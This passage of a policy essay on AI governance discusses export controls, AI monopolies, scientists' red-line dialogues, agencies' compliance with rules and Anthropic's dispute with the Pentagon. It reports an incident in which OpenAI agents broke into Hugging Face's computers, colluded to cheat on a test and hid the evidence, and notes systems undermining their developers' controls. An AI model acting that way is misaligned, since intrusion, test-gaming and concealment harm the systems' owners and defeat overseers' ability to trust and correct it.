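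The January 2026 rule does not require Chinese buyers to test their models or limit their training runs. It restricts China's computing power without offering better access in return for safer conduct, so it is a poor example of enforcing an AI rule. Chinese companies can also buy chips elsewhere. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and every restriction gives China another reason to develop its own chips. The controls do little about chips already delivered, and smugglers evade some of them.

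Controls on models can take effect much faster than a chip embargo, which lets a rival keep using the chips it has. HSF Kramer describes the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic shut off access almost immediately. The order also affected allies. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams had lost access. Allies who cannot rely on American models have more reason to build their own, which would weaken the control in the long run.

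Neither kind of control restrains American agencies. An export licence is needed when a chip or model leaves the country or reaches a foreign national, and the Pentagon can buy its chips at home. Belfield would also let governments make domestic access to large numbers of chips conditional on following the rules for frontier training. He has companies in mind, but a legislature could extend the condition to agencies. That would again rely on public law and its weaknesses of oversight. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply the United States, but both depend on it for their security.

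### A monopoly on frontier AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) identify four potentially viable arrangements for states' military sectors. One, an idea taken from the early nuclear age, is to have a single organisation train all frontier models, which would leave no race to police. The others are a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, close monitoring of AI development in every country, and the dominance of one state that has pulled far ahead.

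They are sceptical about verified limits partly because they find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Inspections are also a particular problem for cyberweapons, which, unlike bombs, may become useless once the other side knows what they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring.

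The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the US government published in 1946, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. If anyone else built a plant for such work, the plant itself would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out its purpose. An AI monopoly would similarly let inspectors treat any large outside training run as forbidden. They would still have to find the run, but they would not have to examine every national laboratory's data and code to decide whether its frontier training was legitimate.

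The monopoly may erode national sovereignty, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Member states would give up the right to develop a technology that their economies and armed forces might come to depend on, and would have to trust the monopoly to share it. The early nuclear plan failed over a similar loss of control. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the United Nations, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place.

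A single state could also seize a monopoly on transformative AI without other states' agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States briefly had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and showed restraint, but they see no reason to expect the same from whoever develops transformative AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this strategy because they think it would provoke rivals to try to sabotage the project before it was complete, and MAIM is supposed to make such sabotage unnecessary.

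Belfield's US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership lies between an international monopoly and a national one. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI models together in facilities with extensive security controls. They would begin with a pilot project and increase their investment as they learned from it. Later they would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

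Belfield's argument is partly about cost. He calculated that if the trends of 2024 continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies or states could pay for that alone. He also argues that a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. But China is unlikely to regard an alliance led by the United States as neutral. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan, so the alliance could look like a bid for dominance for years before China had any assurance about its purpose.

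Under a national monopoly, only domestic law could restrain the agency that ran the project. An international monopoly would do better in principle, because every member's agencies would have to give up frontier training. Belfield proposes that several governments share control with the companies. Allies could withhold money, staff or chip-making equipment if the United States broke the terms. This would restrain a US defence laboratory only if the founding agreement banned frontier training outside the partnership, including classified work, and let the allies check that the laboratory complied.

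## The case for starting with coordination among scientists

Laws, treaties and threats of sabotage all depend on a government acting first. Some researchers would start with scientific coordination, in which scientists from different countries work together on shared findings, tests, standards or limits, with or without a government mandate. They can compare results or test a sensor together without a parliamentary majority or a treaty. Few people expect scientists to police an army, but they could prepare much of what a law or treaty would later rely on. They could also refuse to work on AI that such rules would restrict.

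### What scientists can do before governments agree

Governments that distrust each other may still accept the same measurement. In the earlier assurance game, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds 1/*L*, where *L* is the shared loss from racing. A government that puts *L* at 1.2 has to be more than 83% confident that its rival will hold back. If scientists from both countries persuade it that *L* is closer to 2, just over 50% is enough. It also helps if each government knows that the other has heard the same findings, because it can then guess how the other will choose. But a joint assessment could also lower the estimate of *L*, which would weaken the case for restraint.

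Scientists can also build and test verification tools before a treaty needs them. The Oxford estimate of five years for verifying limits on data centres counts from when serious work begins, so each year of work done now shortens negotiators' wait by a year. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a joint project. They would work out which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how outsiders can check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. The Chinese and US governments would probably trust a verification device more if their own engineers had already tried to break it.

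Another argument is that scientists can keep talking when diplomats cannot. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty and having others criticize their work. It cites a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Western and Chinese scientists discussed limits on AI despite their governments' rivalry. Such contacts might help an official in a crisis judge whether an odd report from the other country is credible.

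The theory behind much of this comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who wrote in 1992 about "epistemic communities", networks of experts whom others recognise as authorities on a policy problem. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a view of what policy should achieve. When a problem is technical and uncertain, leaders often don't know what their country's interest is, so they ask experts. If experts in several countries belong to the same community, their governments receive compatible advice and may adopt compatible policies without anyone forcing them to. The community's influence lasts longer if its members take up posts in ministries and international organisations.

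In this theory, scientists change what a government wants, which would help with agencies that no outsider can punish. This works only if the experts agree with each other and leaders trust them. Gardels similarly argues in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that only disinterested scientists who know AI from the inside can counter the companies and security officials now driving it. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted one of the scientists' meetings, and people could dispute whether AI scientists are disinterested.

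### Five dialogues and their demands on states

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) come closest to an epistemic community that includes both China and the West. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Each of the five so far has produced a joint statement.

- **Oxford, October 2023.** The text in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) called on governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed a defined "red line". The scientists also wanted a third of developers' AI research spending to go to safety.
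- **Beijing, March 2024.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about any of this. States would register large training runs. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules.
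- **Venice, September 2024.** According to Gardels, the scientists proposed an international body of national AI safety authorities, which would see to it that states adopted a minimum set of precautions. Each state would require developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. Independent funds would pay for research on safety and verification, and would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.
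- **Shanghai, July 2025.** IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises a statement prompted by evidence that some existing systems undermine their developers' controls. The signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, an international body to coordinate on them, and research into systems that are safe by design.
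- **London, April 2026.** As reported in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists urged states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. The full text, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) published, assigns a particular responsibility to the United States and China. It recommends thresholds for cyber capabilities that would trigger testing and delayed release, set down in a "legal compact", and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

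The Beijing and Venice proposals went furthest towards enforcement. They included loss of market access, which is a real penalty, and the Venice scientists hoped that states would one day be able to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The London statement is mostly about terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The US and Chinese governments can each act against these groups without trusting the other, so agreement is easier, but the statement largely leaves out the two governments' own conduct.

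None of the recommendations from Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London mentions the AI projects of armed forces or intelligence services. Taken literally, the Beijing red line on cyberattacks would prohibit a military cyber command from having an AI system that could carry out such attacks autonomously. But the enforcement plan in the same statement relies on each government to supervise the developers within its borders, so nobody would supervise the government's own command.

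### Assessment

The IDAIS scientists choose their own topics and can ask states for anything, but no state has to reply. Three other bodies have an official mandate. The table's information on the first comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Its information on the second comes partly from the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

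| Body | Mandate | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned it | More than 100 experts; 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominate an adviser | The experts alone decide what it contains |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in 2025, for non-military AI only | 40 experts from all five UN regions | It reports every year to a meeting of governments |
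| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU launched it in 2024 under another name | Government institutes that test AI, including those of the United States and Britain but not China | It runs joint tests and develops methods |

The first two bodies assess evidence but cannot inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. In the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio, who chairs the report, leaves the next step to policymakers.

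The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

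An annual report is slow for such a fast-moving technology, so the panel also writes shorter briefs. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, the first brief, from September 2026, covers the incident in July in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel found that the agents had worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response had all failed. Governments so had an independent analysis about two months after OpenAI disclosed its role.

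Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-founded IDAIS, so a government should not treat agreement among the three as three independent confirmations.

### Technical standards

A rule needs terms that inspectors in different countries apply in the same way. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains how experts could define such terms. They would first describe behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area. "Self-replication" is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder, since a system that looks for more computing power may be trying to finish a harmless task.

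Developers would then have to prove that their systems do not cross the line. According to the essay, developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot. A state that adopted such a standard strictly might therefore have to ban models already in use, so governments will be tempted to weaken it instead.

Compute thresholds look simpler, but they also need standards. Two countries that both accept a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could still disagree about whether it includes failed training runs, later fine-tuning, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Engineers can settle these questions without deciding what the limit should be.

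Scientists have also begun to agree on what they need to find out. A scientific exchange in May 2026 led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its priorities include assessing the risk of losing control of AI, checking that a system works as specified, and building secure facilities for evaluations. A research agenda can steer funding towards tools that inspectors would need, but it does not oblige anyone to share results.

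### Joint testing

In joint tests, several institutes examine the same system and compare results. Differences can expose a flaw in the method that an institute working alone could miss. The members of the measurement network have tested models in many languages, and in 2025 they tested agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. In December of that year they gave the network its present name, which no longer includes "safety institutes".

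China's absence limits what this network can do for a US-China agreement. The Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese official publicly confirmed the government's support for the association, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter. The conference also released an action plan proposing shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, but Concordia found no clear way of putting it into practice. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expect domestic difficulties and geopolitical tension to affect the association's work.

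American and Chinese institutes could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because neither side would have to reveal its own systems. This would be good practice in comparing methods, but it would not prepare them for models whose owners want to keep them secret, as defence laboratories usually do.

### Advocacy and refusal to work

Scientists' most direct power is their labour, but so far they have mostly used their standing to make public demands. In September 2025, for example, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

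On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They made the request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter later reached 1,324 signatures.

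The employees asked for a brake that governments could use if necessary, and they kept working. A refusal to work would be much harder to organise. Suppose a frontier project can draw on 1,000 specialists and needs at least 400 of them. It stops only if more than 600 refuse, so one person who leaves loses a job and changes almost nothing. A conditional pledge would reduce this problem, because each specialist would promise to stop only once 600 others had promised the same. A rival project abroad would need its own pledge with the same start date. Otherwise the refusal would stop only one side, as a national law would.

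Scientists who refuse to take part may lose leverage as AI research is automated, which is an argument for organising early. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a letter whose signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If automation cut the number of specialists the project needs from 400 to 200, more than 800 of the 1,000 would have to refuse before the project ran short.

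McGinnis objects to a scientists' oath because many governments would not let their scientists keep it. This objection is strongest for classified projects, where staff may not tell outside colleagues what they are asked to build. A pledge among company employees could still affect an agency that depends on companies for its models or hopes to recruit their staff.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

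Some proposals would bring scientists from many countries together in one institution, often modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They thought the main difficulties were that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that companies might not want to share their models.

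Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing that a single international laboratory develop advanced AI while its member states prohibited such work everywhere else. This is a version of the international monopoly discussed earlier. Scientists cannot create it by themselves because only governments can impose the ban.

A safety laboratory would also depend on governments, though less heavily. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could suddenly cut off much of an international staff. A laboratory that worked only on verification would be easier to start, because it would need neither the best models nor military secrets. It could test chips, sensors and inspection methods on small models, with American and Chinese engineers taking turns trying to cheat.

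### Who pays the scientists, and what they can see

Critics doubt that AI scientists are independent enough to restrain the institutions that employ them. The signatories in Shanghai included an employee of Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and staff of a research academy under China's industry ministry. Chatham House favours scientist-led exchanges but warns that politicians can co-opt expertise or reframe it for their own purposes. For example, the state newspaper China Daily reported in 2026 on an initiative about the role of scientific associations in AI governance. The group behind it praised China for consistently balancing development and security, which is the government's own position. In the West, employers can also restrict what scientists reveal. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*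 reports complaints by current and former staff that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

One reply is that scientists with powerful employers are also the ones officials listen to. Readers can give more weight to statements that go against an employer's interest, but "Pacing the Frontier" only partly does so. A slowdown across all AI companies could cost them a great deal of money, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees probably risked little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that a company might welcome a slowdown that applies to all companies at once, because it would free each of them from a prisoner's dilemma.

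Secrecy is a more serious problem for rules on government agencies. The UN panel could analyse the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public. If a defence agency's AI agents had broken out into its classified network, the panel might never have heard of it, and its mandate excludes military AI anyway. Supporters can answer that overseers with clearance need outside scientists' methods more than the scientists themselves. A published test for dangerous capabilities also works on a classified model, but the scientists would have to trust the government's word that someone had run it.

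Their mandates are weak as well. Nobody elected the signatories of the IDAIS statements, and the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel over the objections of the United States, whose cooperation matters most. The bodies that states commissioned largely avoid telling states what to do. This restraint may be necessary for Chinese and Western experts to work on the same text, and independent groups such as IDAIS remain free to make demands based on the findings.

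Scientists may also disagree, which would undermine the shared advice that Haas's theory requires. The programmer Simon Willison describes rival open letters from the summer of 2026. Anthropic did not join other companies in a letter defending open-weight models. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" days after that. Someone can evidently want both a shared way to slow AI development and for China to stay behind, and Chinese scientists are unlikely to share the second aim.

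Much of the preparatory work does not require agreement on such matters. According to Chatham House, experts wrote the interim International AI Safety Report by consensus, stated their uncertainties openly and did not impose a single definition of safety. A verification team needs to agree on even less, mainly what a sensor reading or training log proves. Dong concedes that politics will still affect where the red lines go and which data the tests use.

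## Do governments obey the rules they set for themselves?

Anyone who wants to bind agencies by law has to assume that most would comply. There is little direct evidence about compliance with rules on frontier AI, because governments have barely begun to limit the models their own agencies train. But agencies have long had to follow rules on pollution, software and surveillance, and some have left records that outsiders can examine.

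### Public and private polluters

In the 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs), the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that agencies are harder to regulate than firms. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) sorts their reasons into four obstacles. First, a regulator usually can't cut another agency's funds. Second, the agency has a mission that may conflict with the rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had to provide cheap electricity, and it had a worse environmental record than most private utilities. Third, the regulator has no control over the agency's staff or structure. Fourth, the agency can call on allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars then thought that courts could not settle a dispute between two agencies.

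Koppell objects that Wilson and Rachal looked only at public bodies. Private companies may be just as hard to regulate, in which case Wilson and Rachal's examples show only that regulation is difficult. Koppell compared a few published case studies and found no dramatic differences between public and private organisations, apart from the culture of the relationship and the role of the courts. He calls this a pilot study and admits his coding was subjective.

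Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They expect an organisation to comply when that costs less than a violation. This can be written as

*K* < *p*(1 − *a*)*F* + *R*,

where *K* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance of a penalty, *a* the chance of escaping it on appeal, *F* the penalty and *R* the damage to the organisation's reputation or business. An agency tends to have a higher *K*, because its managers have to win political support for the money. It also has a lower *p*, a higher *a* and a lower *R*.

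Suppose the penalty is 100. A firm with *K* = 50, *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and *R* = 20 expects to lose 65 from a violation, which is more than *K*, so it complies. An agency with *K* = 60, *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.3 and *R* = 5 expects to lose only 33, which is less than *K*, so it violates the rule. The penalty would have to rise to about 196 for the agency to comply.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on two US environmental laws that apply to both public and private facilities. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. About 89% of the utilities were public. They controlled for factors such as size, earlier violations, local poverty and differences between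 states.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Clean air: any violation in a year | About 9% more likely |
| Clean air: high-priority violation | About 20% more likely |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14% more |
| Drinking water: monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more |
| Clean air: financial penalty after a violation | About 20% less likely |
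| Clean air: any punitive measure after a violation | About 1% less likely, which could be chance |
| Drinking water: formal action after a violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The gap is smaller than it looks in percentage terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act in an average year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point, so most public facilities complied in most years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the act, the gap was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to how much the facilities varied.

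The largest gap was in monitoring and reporting. Water utilities broke these rules when they skipped a test, reported a result late or failed to inform the public. Managers have more control over testing and reporting than over the quality of a river, so Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations the better indicator of how ownership affects compliance. AI rules for agencies consist largely of similar duties to test and report.

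More than nine in ten of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 137 were federal. A town's water utility has little in common with an intelligence service, but the differences should make the service harder to regulate, because it has a stronger claim to secrecy and more powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body, lost a series of court cases over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then obtained an exemption from Congress and finished it.

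Nuclear weapons plants are a closer comparison for a defence laboratory. The US Department of Energy long claimed that its authority over atomic energy exempted these plants from ordinary waste law, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected the claim in 1984. Five years later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no one from the department. In 1992 Congress allowed US states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste law. In 2001, *Regulating Government*, by Davies and Probst, still described the department's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Outsiders eventually brought a secretive agency under the law, but by then it had been contaminating its sites for decades.

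### Inventories, extensions and waivers

In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford University published the first systematic check of whether US agencies were following their AI rules, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They examined one statute and two executive orders, and could confirm from public sources that the government had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements. About 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan on their authority to regulate AI, and roughly half had not filed an inventory of their own AI uses. These figures may overstate disobedience, because some agencies may have done the work without publishing it. They also describe the first years of a new policy, when many agencies had few staff who understood it.

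A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had better access, found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five had provided complete information, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In a separate audit in early 2024, it found that one of the two cybersecurity tools on the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory was not AI.

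Such errors are mostly harmless, but an agency can also fail to list a tool because its managers do not know about it. In a 2021 report on facial recognition, the GAO found that law enforcement officers at 14 federal agencies used systems belonging to others, such as police forces or private companies. Thirteen of the agencies did not track which systems their staff used. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used no outside system, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. If that agency had been required to report its tools, its report would have been false even though nobody at headquarters had lied.

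The task is growing quickly. In July 2025 the GAO reported that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their AI uses within a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that their generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. That September it listed 94 government-wide AI requirements but did not test whether agencies had met them.

Deadlines have also moved before agencies had to meet them. Memorandum M-24-10 required safeguards by 1 December 2024 for AI that affects people's rights or safety. That month, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and put 227 of them in this category. The White House budget office had granted extensions of up to a year for many of the 227. Before those extensions ran out, memorandum M-25-21 replaced the earlier one and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI. An agency with an extension could therefore miss the original deadline by 16 months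 without breaking a rule.

M-25-21 also lets an agency keep using a system without a required safeguard if its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and the agency must inform the budget office and publish a summary. This is better than silent non-compliance because outsiders can read the reasons. But the agency also decides which of its systems count as high-impact, so a low number of waivers could mean that it complies well or that it classifies few systems as high-impact.

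### The telephone records programme

Secret agencies publish little that auditors or scholars could count, so much of the evidence about them comes from leaks. One well-documented case is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of telephone records, which showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. President George W. Bush authorised the collection in October 2001 without court approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began to approve it in May 2006. That court meets in secret, and at the time its judges normally heard only the government's side. They relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and accepted that the call records of practically everyone in the country were relevant.

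The judges allowed analysts to search the records only with numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. The agency had described the list inaccurately to the court for nearly three years. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguards had never worked effectively, and for several months he required the NSA to get the court's approval before searching a number, except in emergencies. The court learned of the breach only because the government reported it.

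Congress knew less than the court. The intelligence committees received briefings, and the executive prepared a classified explanation for all members before the votes to renew the law in 2010 and 2011, but in 2011 the House committee did not share it with other members. That year, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned the public that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied that it did not, or at least not wittingly.

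Three months later, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer and could now show that the programme affected it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised the collection, but did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional. Congress ended bulk collection within weeks through the USA Freedom Act. In September 2020 another appeals court, in California, held that the programme had violated the law and might have been unconstitutional. It still upheld the convictions of the four men who had brought the challenge, because the records had not tainted the evidence against them. Clapper faced no charges, and the five-year deadline for bringing them passed in March 2018.

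After 2006 the NSA had a judge's approval, and most of the programme followed the law as that judge understood it. A larger failure than any disobedience was that the executive and a secret court had settled on a reading of the law that no opponent had the chance to challenge. An AI law could fail in the same way. If it required notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, an agency might persuade a judge with security clearance that ten linked runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each count separately, and nobody outside would learn that the threshold had lost most of its effect.

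The USA Freedom Act reduced this danger for surveillance by letting the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and by requiring the executive to review important opinions for publication. An AI law could copy both measures. They help against bad interpretations of the law, but not against an agency that gives the court false information.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

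A supplier can also set rules for an agency. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used the company's Claude models in classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon then demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused in February to drop these limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

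Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced within weeks that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal decision on 3 March. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth relied on both a section of the US code on military procurement and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The decision barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts, including the work of other contractors.

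Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin made her preliminary injunction permanent on 27 August. According to news reports quoted in the blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she left the military wide latitude to choose its suppliers but held that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair procedure. Her ruling removed the designation made under the procurement law.

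The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other models before the other case was decided. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was close to completion. Two weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the judges reached a different result. The procurement law requires a bad motive, which Lin did not find, but the majority held that the 2018 act does not. Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and the judges gave the government the benefit of the doubt because national security was involved. They pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic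 had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act also required malice.

The two courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the majority in Washington saw the designation as a response to failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals ruling and notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. The Pentagon could obey Lin's order and still keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

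The dispute was still open at the start of December 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before the required review and justified it afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The second designation stands until the court does so.

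Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, confirmed on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, much broader restrictions than the two limits Anthropic has described. He also says the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service.

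Anthropic kept its limits on its own product but could not make the Pentagon accept them for AI in general. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in its classified systems, and it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. A supplier has the most influence before the agency finds a substitute. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A large supplier can therefore afford to refuse, though a small one that depends on defence contracts probably can't.

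Suppliers would have more power if they all insisted on the same limits, but each could win business by offering looser terms. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI enforces these terms, the Pentagon gained less freedom by changing suppliers than the dispute suggests, though this relies on the company's own account of its contracts. OpenAI also says companies should not decide such limits alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

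If an agency breaks a contract's limits on a classified network, the company that supplied the model may never learn of it, but a model trained to refuse a request does so without outside monitoring. The judges in Washington treated such refusals as evidence that Claude was unreliable. If their ruling stands, training a model to refuse certain military tasks gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude the supplier. An agency can avoid both contractual limits and built-in refusals by training its own models.

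### Breaches that nobody finds

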